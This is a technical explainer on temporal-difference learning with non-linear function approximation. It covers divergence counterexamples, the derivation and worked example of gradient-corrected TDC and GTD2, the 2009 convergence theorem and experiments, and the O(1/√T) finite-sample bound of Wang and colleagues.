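# Finite-sample convergence of gradient temporal-difference learning with non-linear function approximation

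## What is a learned value function, and why can temporal-difference learning diverge?

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, is a reinforcement learning method for predicting long-run reward. It keeps an estimate of the future reward from each situation. After every step, it moves that estimate a little towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next situation. TD learning takes little computation and often works well, but its estimates can grow without limit, even on problems where the correct estimates are all zero.

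Maei, Szepesvári and colleagues, in *Convergent Temporal-Difference Learning with Arbitrary Smooth Function Approximation*, gave the first TD-style methods that provably converge when the estimate comes from a neural network or another smooth non-linear function. Their proof covers the limit of infinitely many updates and gives no convergence rate. Wang, Zou and Zhou (2021), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation*, proved a rate for TDC (TD learning with gradient correction), which descends an objective called the mean-square projected Bellman error. After T updates, the expected squared gradient of that objective is O(1/√T), with an extra factor of log T if the data come from a single trajectory. Here O(1/√T) means at most some constant times 1/√T once T is large. The constant does not depend on T but can be enormous, so the notation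 describes how fast the error shrinks, not how large it is.

### Values, and the TD update

The usual model is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r$ for each move, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. For example, a machine is either working or broken. On a working day, the operator can run it gently, which earns 1 and never breaks it, or hard, which earns 2 and breaks it half the time. A broken machine earns nothing that day and works again the next. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 tomorrow counts as 0.9 today.

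A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state; "always run it gently" is one. Its value function is the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state when the operator follows it:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_{t+1} \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

Under the gentle policy, a working machine is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. A broken one is worth 9, because the same income starts one day later. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[r + \gamma V^\pi(s')]$. For the working machine, the equation is 10 = 1 + 0.9 × 10.

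TD learning turns that equation into a correction rule. Suppose the current estimate for a working machine is 8. After one gentle day the two sides of the equation differ by the TD error,

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s) = 1 + 0.9\times 8 - 8 = 0.2,$$

so 8 was too low. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.5 the estimate moves to 8.1.

A table with one entry per state works for a machine with two states and is hopeless for the game of Go. Function approximation replaces the table with a formula or network $V_\theta$ that has a manageable number of parameters $\theta$. A crude one for the machine has a single parameter, with value $\theta$ when it is working and $\theta/2$ when it is broken. No choice of $\theta$ gives both 10 and 9, and any change to one estimate drags the other along. Write $\phi_\theta(s)$ for the gradient of $V_\theta(s)$ in $\theta$, here 1 and 1/2. If this gradient does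 not depend on $\theta$, the approximation is linear, and its entries go by the name of features. The ordinary TD update is then

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi_\theta(s).$$

The TD update uses only part of the gradient of the squared TD error, so it is not gradient descent on that error. The error depends on $\theta$ through both $V_\theta(s)$ and $V_\theta(s')$, so the gradient of $\tfrac12\delta^2$ is $\delta(\gamma\phi_\theta(s') - \phi_\theta(s))$. TD omits the $\gamma\delta\phi_\theta(s')$ term because it treats the target $r + \gamma V_\theta(s')$ as fixed, although the target changes with $\theta$.

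Perhaps the update descends some other objective? In general there is none. Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019), in *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, study the average update in the limit of tiny steps,

$$\dot\theta = -\nabla V(\theta)^\top D(I-\gamma P)\,(V(\theta) - V^\pi),$$

where $V(\theta)$ lists the estimates for all states, $P$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds the long-run share of time in each state. If the right-hand side were minus the gradient of something, its matrix of derivatives would have to be symmetric, as every matrix of second derivatives is. Usually it is not. The exception, which Yann Ollivier pointed out in 2018, is a reversible chain, where moves from $s$ to $s'$ are as frequent in the long run as moves from $s'$ to $s$. There TD really does go downhill, whatever the approximation.

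### Where the data come from

On-policy data come from following the target policy $\pi$, the policy under evaluation. Off-policy data come from a different behaviour policy $\pi_b$, as when learning from old records or when the target policy explores too little. Suppose the operator tosses a coin each working day to choose between gentle and hard, and we want to estimate the value of always choosing gentle. The importance ratio $\rho = \pi(a|s)/\pi_b(a|s)$ is 1/0.5 = 2 on gentle days and 0 on hard ones. Multiplying each TD update by $\rho$ makes its average over the actions in a given state equal to the average update under the target policy.

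The ratio corrects for the difference in how the two operators choose actions, but not for the difference in how often they encounter each state. The machine is broken one day in five under the coin-tossing operator, but never again after the first repair under the gentle operator. This mismatch can make TD diverge.

Theorists also make one of two assumptions about how samples are related. With i.i.d. samples, each transition starts from a state drawn independently from the stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time spent in each state (here 80% working, 20% broken). Markovian samples are consecutive steps of one trajectory, so each depends on the one before. In this example, the day after a breakdown is always a working day. Data from a running system are normally Markovian, but proofs are easier for i.i.d. samples.

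### Divergence with off-policy data

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* that TD converges with probability one when it uses linear features and on-policy data, given suitably shrinking step sizes. This guarantee depends on both the linear features and the on-policy data.

A two-state chain in *TD Convergence* (2023) shows how off-policy data can cause divergence. All rewards are zero, and the estimates are $\theta$ for state 1 and $2\theta$ for state 2, so $\theta = 0$ is exactly right. State 1 always leads to state 2, which either repeats or, with probability $p$, ends the episode. If $\theta$ is positive, an update in state 1 has TD error $2\gamma\theta - \theta$, which is positive when $\gamma$ exceeds 1/2. The update then raises $\theta$, but it raises the target $2\gamma\theta$ by more. Updates in state 2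 lower $\theta$. On-policy, each visit to state 1 brings on average $1/p$ visits to state 2, with a combined downward push of at least $4\theta$ against an upward push of less than $\theta$. If off-policy data samples state 1 too often, the upward push becomes the larger one and $\theta$ moves away from 0.

In Leemon Baird's 1995 "star" counterexample, the estimates diverge in the same way even though every state is weighted equally. In the seven-state version, the target policy always leads to state 7, and all rewards are again zero. The value function has eight weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_8$. The estimate is $2\theta_i + \theta_8$ for each state $i$ from 1 to 6, and $\theta_7 + 2\theta_8$ for state 7. In *Fast Gradient-Descent Methods for Temporal-Difference Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, Sutton, Maei and colleagues (2009) used $\gamma = 0.99$ and started with $\theta_7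 = 10$ and all other weights at 1, so the initial estimates were 3 for states 1 to 6 and 12 for state 7.

Each outer state then has a TD error of 0.99 × 12 − 3 = 8.88, and all six errors push up the shared weight $\theta_8$, which is doubled in state 7's estimate. The central state's own error is only −0.12. Before scaling by the step size, the seven updates together raise the outer estimates by about 89 and the central one by about 106, which widens the gap that produced the errors. TD diverged in the experiment by Sutton and colleagues. On-policy data would come almost entirely from state 7, where the update pulls the estimate down.

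TD can also diverge on examples other than the star. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that for any fixed sampling distribution over two or more states, chosen without regard to the dynamics, there is a Markov chain and a linear approximation on which TD diverges.

### Divergence with a non-linear function

The second counterexample, also from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, needs no off-policy data at all. It is a chain of three states with no choices to make. From each state the process stays put with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves on around the cycle 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. Every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere, and the chain spends a third of its time in each state. The estimate has one parameter:

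$$V_\theta(s) = \big(a(s)\cos k\theta + b(s)\sin k\theta\big)\,e^{\eta\theta}.$$

Here $k = \sqrt3/2 \approx 0.866$ and $\eta$ is a small positive constant. The vector $a$ is any non-zero vector whose entries sum to zero, and

$$b = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt3}\,(a_3 - a_2,\; a_1 - a_3,\; a_2 - a_1),$$

which is $a$ turned through a right angle in the plane of vectors that sum to zero. As $\theta$ grows, the three estimates trace an outward spiral in that plane. The correct answer, zero, lies at the inner end, at $\theta \to -\infty$.

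Maei and colleagues use $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.05$ and $a = (100, -70, -30)$. With these values, each full turn lengthens the vector of estimates by about 44%. (Their printed $b$ has the entries for states 2 and 3 swapped, so it is not perpendicular to $a$.) For the same values and the original cycle, the average TD update at $\theta = 0$ is as follows.

| State | Estimate | Expected next estimate | Average TD error | Slope $\phi_\theta(s)$ | Error × slope |
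|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 35 | −68.5 | 25 | −1712.5 |
| 2 | −70 | 15 | 83.5 | 61.5 | 5135.3 |
| 3 | −30 | −50 | −15 | −86.5 | 1297.5 |

The mean of the last column is about +1573, so the update increases $\theta$, moving it away from zero. If the three values were stored separately in a table, each would change according to its own TD error, and they would converge. With a single parameter, the values can only move along the spiral, and the component of the correction along the spiral points outward.

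The same thing happens at every other $\theta$. Write $V$ for the vector of estimates and $V^\perp$ for $V$ turned through a right angle in the direction the spiral winds. Taking the expected next estimate halves $V$ and turns it by 60 degrees the same way, so $PV = \tfrac14 V + \tfrac{\sqrt3}{4}V^\perp$. The slope of the curve is $\eta V + kV^\perp$. Multiply out, using the fact that $V$ and $V^\perp$ are perpendicular and equally long:

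$$\mathbb{E}[\delta\phi] = \tfrac13\,(\eta V + kV^\perp)^\top(\gamma PV - V) = \tfrac13\,\|V\|^2\Big(\tfrac{3\gamma}{8} - \eta\big(1-\tfrac{\gamma}{4}\big)\Big).$$

The bracket does not contain $\theta$. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is positive whenever $\eta$ is below about 0.435, so with $\eta = 0.05$ the average update is positive everywhere and $\theta$ never stops rising. The rise also accelerates, because $\|V\|^2$ grows like $e^{2\eta\theta}$. Smaller steps only delay it. (With a single parameter the average update is trivially the downhill slope of some function, here a negative multiple of $e^{2\eta\theta}$. But that function has no minimum, and it falls as the estimates get worse.)

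This calculation covers only the average update, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy did not give a full proof for the random algorithm either. Experiments are consistent with the calculation. *Kalman Temporal Differences* (2014) reports that TD diverges on the chain with $\eta = 0.05$ and starting values (10, −7, −3). *Should All Temporal Difference Learning Use Emphasis?* (2019) reports the same outward spiral from (10, 10, −20).

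Whether TD diverges here depends on the direction of the cycle. Reversing the cycle changes the sign of the term $3\gamma/8$, which makes the average update negative everywhere, so TD moves toward the correct answer. Brandfonbrener and Bruna tested intermediate cases by adding backward moves to the chain with increasing probability, and TD began to converge once that probability was high enough.

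Whether TD diverges also depends on the vectors $a$ and $b$. Wang and colleagues test TDC on spirals of this form, but with two pairs of vectors that lack the right-angle relation. For both pairs, the average TD update is negative at $\theta = 0$ and again once in every turn, whichever way the cycle runs, so it cannot drive $\theta$ to infinity. Their experiments can therefore show TDC converging only on problems where ordinary TD does not diverge.

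Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their function "somewhat contrived" and left open whether neural networks could behave the same way. Brandfonbrener and Bruna have since shown that some smooth function makes on-policy TD diverge on any chain for which the matrix $D(I-\gamma P)$ has a non-real eigenvalue, so the chain in the original example is not special. They also studied homogeneous functions, a class in which they include networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through). For these functions, the estimates cannot diverge to infinity under the average on-policy update, because they keep returning to, or arbitrarily near, a bounded region around zero. The theorem does not say that they settle there, and it does not cover off-policy data.

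## How does gradient-corrected TD work when the value function is non-linear?

Gradient TD methods run stochastic gradient descent on an objective that is zero exactly where the average TD update is zero. Sutton and colleagues developed this approach for linear features in 2009. Maei and colleagues extended it to smooth non-linear functions later that year, in a paper that Wang and colleagues cite as Bhatnagar et al.

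### The linear case

The Bellman operator $T$ turns a set of estimates into a set of one-step targets: $(TV)(s)$ is the expected value of $r + \gamma V(s')$ when the target policy picks the action in $s$. In this notation the Bellman equation is $V^\pi = TV^\pi$. For any other estimate the difference $TV_\theta - V_\theta$ is the Bellman error, and its entry for state $s$ is the expected TD error there. An obvious objective is the mean-square Bellman error,

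$$\|TV_\theta - V_\theta\|_D^2, \qquad \|v\|_D^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2,$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of the data that starts in state $s$.

Minimizing the mean-square Bellman error can give wrong estimates for states whose values could be represented exactly. In an example from Sutton and colleagues, episodes start in state A1 or A2 with equal probability. A1 leads to B, which ends the episode with reward 1, and A2 leads to C, which ends it with reward 0. There is no discounting. A1 and A2 have identical features, so they must share one estimate, and the best shared estimate is 1/2. The true values of B and C are 1 and 0, but using them as estimates leaves Bellman errors of 1/2 at A1 and −1/2 at A2. Changing the estimates to 3/4 for B and 1/4 for C lowers the mean-square Bellman error, even though both estimates are then wrong.

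The remedy is to count only the part of the Bellman error that the features can express. With linear features, the estimates $V_\theta$ that some $\theta$ can produce form a flat subspace, and the projection $\Pi$ takes any set of values to the nearest point in it, measured by $\|\cdot\|_D$. The mean-square projected Bellman error (MSPBE) is

$$J(\theta) = \|\Pi(TV_\theta - V_\theta)\|_D^2.$$

In the example, every available change affects the values of A1 and A2 equally, so the projection averages their errors of 1/2 and −1/2 to zero. The MSPBE is therefore zero when B and C have their correct values.

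The next difficulty is estimating the gradient from data. For the unprojected objective, the gradient at state $s$ is proportional to $\mathbb{E}[\delta|s]\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla\delta|s]$, a product of two averages over the next state. Multiplying $\delta$ by $\nabla\delta$ from the same transition estimates the average of the product instead. (If $x$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the square of its average is 0 but the average of its square is 1.) An unbiased estimate needs two independent next states from the same $s$, which is known as the double-sampling problem. A simulator can supply both, but running a real machine hard for a day produces only one next state.

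The MSPBE has a milder version of it. Its gradient in the linear case satisfies

$$-\tfrac12\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\phi - \gamma\phi')\phi^\top\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\phi\phi^\top\big]^{-1}\;\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi],$$

where $\phi$ and $\phi'$ are the features of $s$ and $s'$, and the averages run over data from the behaviour policy. (Sutton and colleagues have no $\rho$, because in their setting the actions already follow the target policy and only the starting states may have an arbitrary distribution.) These averages run over all states, so the samples need not share a starting state, but one transition still cannot stand in for all three factors. The inverse matrix is also expensive. With $n$ parameters it has $n^2$ entries.

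Sutton and colleagues avoid both problems with a second weight vector $\omega$, which learns the product of the last two factors while $\theta$ learns the values. This leaves a single expectation multiplied by a known vector, and one transition gives an unbiased sample of that product.

Linear TDC provably converges with probability one to the TD fixed point when samples are independent and the step size for $\theta$ shrinks faster than the step size for $\omega$. The starting states can have any distribution for which two matrices of averages, one of them $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$, are invertible. On Baird's star, where TD diverges, TDC converged with step sizes of 0.05 for $\theta$ and 0.5 for $\omega$. The proof doesn't cover this example, because it has eight weights for seven states and so $\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$ is not invertible.

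### From a fixed plane to a tangent plane

When $V_\theta$ is non-linear, the estimates it can produce form a curved surface. In the spiral example, which is the simplest case, this surface is a curve in the three-dimensional space of values for the three states. One could still define the projection as the nearest point on the surface, but finding that point means minimising $\|V_{\theta'} - TV_\theta\|_D$ over all $\theta'$. For a neural network, this is a non-convex regression problem that must be solved again after every update.

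Maei and colleagues project onto the tangent plane at the current $\theta$ instead. They reason that $\theta$ changes very little in one step, and over a small distance the surface is nearly flat. In symbols, a small change $u$ in the parameters gives

$$V_{\theta+u} \approx V_\theta + \Phi_\theta u,$$

where row $s$ of the matrix $\Phi_\theta$ is the gradient $\phi_\theta(s)^\top$. The tangent plane is the set of all points $V_\theta + \Phi_\theta u$.

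To project the Bellman error, find the $u$ for which $\Phi_\theta u$ comes closest to it:

$$\min_u \|TV_\theta - V_\theta - \Phi_\theta u\|_D^2.$$

This is ordinary weighted least squares. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\Phi_\theta^\top D\Phi_\theta\, u = \Phi_\theta^\top D(TV_\theta - V_\theta)$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the weights $d(s)$. Both sides are averages over the data. The matrix on the left is $A_\theta = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$, and the right-hand side is $\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$, because the average of $\rho\delta$ in state $s$ is the Bellman error there. If $A_\theta$ has an inverse, the solution is

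$$\omega(\theta) = A_\theta^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi].$$

The projected error is $\Phi_\theta\,\omega(\theta)$, and its squared length is $\omega(\theta)^\top A_\theta\,\omega(\theta)$, so

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]^\top A_\theta^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi].$$

The objective $J(\theta)$ has the same form as in the linear case, except that $\phi$ and $A_\theta$ now depend on $\theta$. Since $A_\theta^{-1}$ is positive definite, $J(\theta) = 0$ exactly when $\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi] = 0$, which is the definition of a TD fixed point. The objective therefore keeps the solutions that TD would have if it converged.

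The derivation also shows that $\omega(\theta)$ is the vector of least-squares weights for predicting the corrected TD error $\rho\delta$ from the gradient $\phi$, so $\phi^\top\omega(\theta)$ is the predicted TD error in state $s$.

The drawback of using the tangent plane is that the projection changes during learning. On the spiral, raising $\theta$ by about 1.8 rotates the tangent line by 90 degrees, so the projection can preserve a Bellman error in full at one $\theta$ and remove it entirely at another. The gradient has to account for this change in the projection.

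### The gradient, term by term

Write $g = \mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$, so that $J = g^\top A_\theta^{-1} g$. Let $\partial_i$ be the derivative with respect to the $i$-th parameter. The derivative of an inverse matrix is $\partial_i(A^{-1}) = -A^{-1}(\partial_i A)A^{-1}$, and $A_\theta^{-1}g$ is $\omega(\theta)$, shortened here to $\omega$. The product rule then gives

$$-\tfrac12\,\partial_i J = -(\partial_i g)^\top\omega + \tfrac12\,\omega^\top(\partial_i A_\theta)\,\omega.$$

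In the first term, $\theta$ affects $g$ through both the TD error and the gradient $\phi$. The TD error has gradient $\nabla\delta = \gamma\phi' - \phi$, and the derivative of $\phi$ is the matrix of second derivatives $\nabla^2 V_\theta(s)$, the Hessian. Collecting all the components into a vector turns the first term into

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho(\phi - \gamma\phi')\phi^\top\big]\omega \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\rho\delta\,\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega\big].$$

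The second term comes from the change in $A_\theta = \mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^\top]$. Differentiating the two copies of $\phi$ gives two equal contributions, which cancel the factor of one half:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\phi^\top\omega)\,\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega\big].$$

One more simplification uses the fact that $\rho$ averages to 1 in every state. Hence $\mathbb{E}[\rho\phi\phi^\top]\omega = A_\theta\omega$, which is $\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$ by the definition of $\omega$. Altogether,

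$$-\tfrac12\nabla J(\theta) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]}_{\text{TD update}} \;-\; \underbrace{\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\,\phi'\phi^\top]\,\omega}_{\text{correction}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\,\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega\big]}_{\text{curvature term } h}.$$

(The 2009 paper prints the TD term with the wrong sign in the last line of its theorem. Maei (2011), in *Gradient Temporal-Difference Learning Algorithms*, the thesis that grew out of this work, has it right.)

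The first two terms are the same as in linear TDC, but the curvature term $h$ is new. Its factor $\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega$ averages, in each state, to the part of the Bellman error that the tangent plane cannot express. The term $h$ vanishes if $V_\theta$ is linear, because there is no curvature, and at any TD fixed point, because $\omega = 0$ there. It also vanishes on average if the Bellman error lies in the tangent plane, because the factor then averages to zero in each state.

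It would be easy to take $h$ for a small refinement, and on the spiral it is anything but. With the values from the earlier table ($\theta = 0$, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.05$), the three terms come to:

| Term | Contribution to $-\tfrac12\nabla J$ |
|---|---|
| TD update | +1573 |
| Correction | −354 |
| Curvature term, $-h$ | −1251 |
| Total | −31 |

Including $h$ makes the update point inward, whereas without it the update would still push $\theta$ outward, away from the correct values. The same proportions hold at every $\theta$, because all three terms scale with the squared length of the vector of estimates. On this spiral, $J(\theta)$ is always about 0.119 times the mean squared estimate. The true values are all zero, so descending $J$ here is the same as reducing the error in the values.

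### The updates, line by line

The gradient formula still contains $\omega(\theta)$, which nobody can compute without the full averages. TDC therefore keeps a running estimate $\omega$ and improves it alongside $\theta$. For each transition from $s$ to $s'$, the algorithm computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
\delta &= r + \gamma V_\theta(s') - V_\theta(s),\\
h &= (\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\,\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega,\\
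\omega &\leftarrow \omega + \beta\,(\rho\delta - \phi^\top\omega)\,\phi,\\
\theta &\leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\rho\delta\,\phi - \gamma\rho\,\phi'(\phi^\top\omega) - h\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

The last two lines both use the old values of $\theta$ and $\omega$.

The $\omega$ update is stochastic gradient descent for the regression described above. It moves the predicted TD error $\phi^\top\omega$ towards the observed $\rho\delta$. With $\theta$ fixed, the expected update is zero only when $A_\theta\omega = \mathbb{E}[\rho\delta\phi]$, that is, when $\omega = \omega(\theta)$. The $\theta$ update is a one-sample version of the gradient formula, with the current $\omega$ in place of $\omega(\theta)$. It is unbiased when $\omega = \omega(\theta)$ and the sample comes from the stationary distribution. The tracking error $\omega - \omega(\theta)$ biases it, which is why the original analysis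 makes $\omega$ learn on a faster time scale.

Both versions of the algorithm bound one of the parameter vectors, mainly for the proof. Maei and colleagues return $\theta$ to a chosen bounded set $C$ whenever an update takes it outside, which they expect to happen rarely if $C$ is large. Wang and colleagues limit the length of $\omega$ instead and leave $\theta$ unconstrained.

GTD2, the companion algorithm, comes from the same gradient before the last simplification. Its $\omega$ update is identical, but its $\theta$ update is

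$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(\rho(\phi - \gamma\phi')(\phi^\top\omega) - h\big).$$

At $\omega = \omega(\theta)$ the two updates have the same average, but they behave very differently early in training because TDC uses the observed TD error, while GTD2 uses a prediction of it. If $\omega$ starts at zero, the first TDC step is an ordinary TD step, while GTD2 leaves $\theta$ unchanged until $\omega$ moves away from zero. In Sutton and colleagues' linear experiments on four small on-policy problems, GTD2 learned more slowly than TDC, and TDC was about as fast as TD. Maei's thesis corrects some mislabelled plots from those experiments and describes TDC as a bit slower than TD for on-policy problems.

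### The cost of the curvature term

A Hessian looks prohibitive. For the 63,303 parameters in the Go experiment below, it has about four billion entries. But the algorithm never needs the matrix itself, only its product with $\omega$, and

$$\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega = \nabla\big(\phi_\theta(s)^\top\omega\big) \quad\text{with } \omega \text{ held fixed}.$$

The quantity in brackets is a scalar, so the product is the gradient of a scalar function. Barak Pearlmutter showed in 1994 how to compute such products exactly for neural networks, in time proportional to the number of parameters. An update therefore takes a constant multiple of the computation needed for a TD update, regardless of the network's size.

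Maei works out the case of one sigmoid unit, $V_\theta(s) = \sigma(\theta^\top x)$, where $x$ describes the state and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. Its gradient is $V(1-V)x$, and

$$\nabla^2V_\theta(s)\,\omega = V(1-V)(1-2V)\,(x^\top\omega)\,x.$$

This takes one inner product and one rescaling of $x$.

Cheap arithmetic did not make the method popular. Patterson, White and White (2021), in *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error for Off-policy Value Estimation in Reinforcement Learning*, report that the version with Hessian-vector products "has not been widely adopted". They also explain where the second derivatives come from. The MSPBE can be written as a maximum over functions $f$ that try to predict the TD error:

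$$J(\theta) = \max_f \sum_s d(s)\,\big(2\,\mathbb{E}[\rho\delta|s]\,f(s) - f(s)^2\big).$$

In the 2009 objective, $f$ must have the form $\phi_\theta(s)^\top\omega$. The set of permitted functions therefore changes with $\theta$, and the objective's gradient includes the Hessian. If $f$ comes from a fixed set, such as the functions a network with its own weights can represent, the gradient has no Hessian term, but the objective and its guarantees are different.

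*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (Elelimy, Daley and colleagues, 2025) builds on this second approach and keeps the names TDC and GTD2 for the versions without a Hessian. In recent work, "non-linear TDC" may therefore refer to an algorithm that the theorem of Wang and colleagues does not cover. Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms still use the ordinary TD update, according to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Elelimy and White, 2026).

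### One update by hand

Take a value function with one parameter, $V_\theta(s) = \tanh(\theta x_s)$, where the number $x_s$ describes the state. Its first two derivatives in $\theta$ are

$$\phi_\theta(s) = x_s(1 - V_\theta(s)^2), \qquad \nabla^2V_\theta(s) = -2x_s^2\,V_\theta(s)\,(1 - V_\theta(s)^2).$$

Suppose $\theta = 0.5$ and $\omega = 0.5$. A transition from a state with $x_s = 1$ to one with $x_{s'} = 2$ gives a reward of 0.2. The behaviour policy chooses the action with probability 1/2 and the target policy always chooses it, so $\rho = 2$. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$.

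| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $V_\theta(s)$ | tanh 0.5 | 0.462 |
| $V_\theta(s')$ | tanh 1 | 0.762 |
| $\phi$ | 1 × (1 − 0.462²) | 0.786 |
| $\phi'$ | 2 × (1 − 0.762²) | 0.840 |
| $\nabla^2V_\theta(s)$ | −2 × 0.462 × 0.786 | −0.727 |
| $\delta$ | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.762 − 0.462 | 0.423 |
| Predicted TD error, $\phi\omega$ | 0.786 × 0.5 | 0.393 |
| $\rho\delta - \phi\omega$ | 0.847 − 0.393 | 0.453 |
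| $h$ | 0.453 × (−0.727) × 0.5 | −0.165 |

(The results come from unrounded values, so the last digit can differ.)

The prediction of the TD error was too low, so $\omega$ rises:

$$\omega \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.1\times 0.453\times 0.786 = 0.536.$$

For $\theta$, the TD term is 0.847 × 0.786 = 0.666, and the correction is 0.9 × 2 × 0.840 × 0.393 = 0.595. Subtracting a negative $h$ adds 0.165:

$$\theta \leftarrow 0.5 + 0.05\times(0.666 - 0.595 + 0.165) = 0.512.$$

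Ordinary TD, which treats the target as fixed, would have moved $\theta$ to 0.533, almost three times as far. The correction removes most of the TD step, and the curvature term restores some of it. GTD2 would have moved $\theta$ to 0.509 on the same data.

### The 2009 theorem

Maei and colleagues proved that $\theta$ converges with probability one to a set of stable resting points of gradient descent on $J$ within $C$, for both non-linear GTD2 and non-linear TDC. $J$ need not be zero at such a point. The point can also lie on the edge of $C$, if the downhill direction there leads out of $C$.

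The theorem requires $V_\theta$ to have three continuous derivatives and $A_\theta$ to be invertible at every $\theta$ in $C$. The step sizes $\alpha_k$ and $\beta_k$ must each have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and the ratio $\alpha_k/\beta_k$ must go to zero. For example, $\alpha_k = 1/k$ and $\beta_k = 1/k^{2/3}$ meet these conditions.

The proof relies on the ratio condition. Eventually $\theta$ moves so slowly compared with $\omega$ that it is effectively constant in the $\omega$ update. The $\omega$ update is then a linear regression with a fixed solution, and $\omega$ approaches $\omega(\theta)$. On the slower timescale we can replace $\omega$ by $\omega(\theta)$, and the average $\theta$ update becomes $-\tfrac12\nabla J(\theta)$, which is gradient descent on $J$.

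The setting is on-policy, without importance ratios. The 2009 paper's proof requires the noise in each update to average to zero given everything that came before, which does not hold for consecutive states of a single trajectory. The paper describes the sampled states as a stationary Markov process, which seems to allow such a trajectory, but Maei's thesis explicitly assumes i.i.d. samples. The theorem gives no convergence rate.

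### The 2009 experiments

In the first experiment, Maei and colleagues ran TD, GTD2 and TDC on the spiral for about 3,000 steps and tracked $\sqrt{J}$. TD diverged, while GTD2 and TDC converged to the correct values.

This demonstration was run under favourable conditions, because the updates were exact averages rather than samples and so had no noise. The correct answer lies at $\theta \to -\infty$, outside any bounded set $C$, and the paper states that its theorems do not apply. The algorithms ran without the projection onto $C$ and with constant step sizes, rescaled to cope with a nearly flat objective. For TDC, the step sizes were $\alpha = 0.5$ for $\theta$ and $\beta = 0.05$ for $\omega$, so $\theta$ had the larger step size by a factor of ten, whereas the theorem requires it to have the smaller one. TDC still converged, which suggests that a wide separation of time scales is not always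 necessary, at least without noise.

The task in the second, much larger experiment was to predict the winner in 9×9 Go when both players choose random legal moves. The value function applied a logistic function to a weighted sum of 969,894 yes-or-no features, one for each possible pattern of stones in small regions of the board. Patterns that are equivalent by symmetry shared weights, which left 63,303 parameters. The reward was 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Each run trained on 5,000 games, and its error was the root-mean-square difference between predictions and results over 2,500 new games. Errors were averaged over 50 runs for each setting.

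TDC's error was very close to TD's over a wide range of step sizes, and GTD2's was slightly worse. The fourth method compared, Baird's residual gradient algorithm, also did slightly worse than TD. It does gradient descent on the squared TD error, using a single sample of the next state.

The Go experiment shows that the correction and curvature terms do little harm to accuracy on a problem with tens of thousands of parameters. It is much weaker evidence about stability, because the data were on-policy, the only non-linearity was one logistic function at the output, and TD also learned without difficulty. Computing $J$ was also infeasible on a problem this large, so the experiment could not show whether TDC was reaching a stationary point of its own objective.

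## What exactly does the O(1/√T) bound say?

Wang and colleagues added a convergence rate in terms of the number of updates $T$, which was missing from the 2009 theorem. Their result also covers off-policy data and samples from a single trajectory.

The bound measures progress by $\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient of the MSPBE $J$, which is zero exactly at the stationary points of $J$. A bound on $J$ itself would be more informative, but it is harder to obtain because $J$ is non-convex when $V_\theta$ is non-linear, and a gradient method can end up in a local minimum far above the lowest value.

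### The theorem

Fix $T$ in advance and keep both step sizes constant during the run, with $\alpha$ of order $T^{-a}$ for $\theta$ and $\beta$ of order $T^{-b}$ for $\omega$. The exponents must satisfy $\tfrac12 \le a \le 1$ and $0 < b \le a$. Draw a whole number $W$ uniformly from 0 to $T-1$, run TDC for $W$ updates and return $\theta_W$. If $V_\theta$ and the data meet certain conditions, such as smoothness and bounded importance ratios, Theorem 1 gives for i.i.d. samples

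$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_W)\|^2 = O\big(T^{a-1} + T^{-b} + T^{b-1}\big),$$

and for Markovian samples

$$\mathbb{E}\|\nabla J(\theta_W)\|^2 = O\big(T^{a-1}\log T + T^{-b}\log T + T^{b-1}\big).$$

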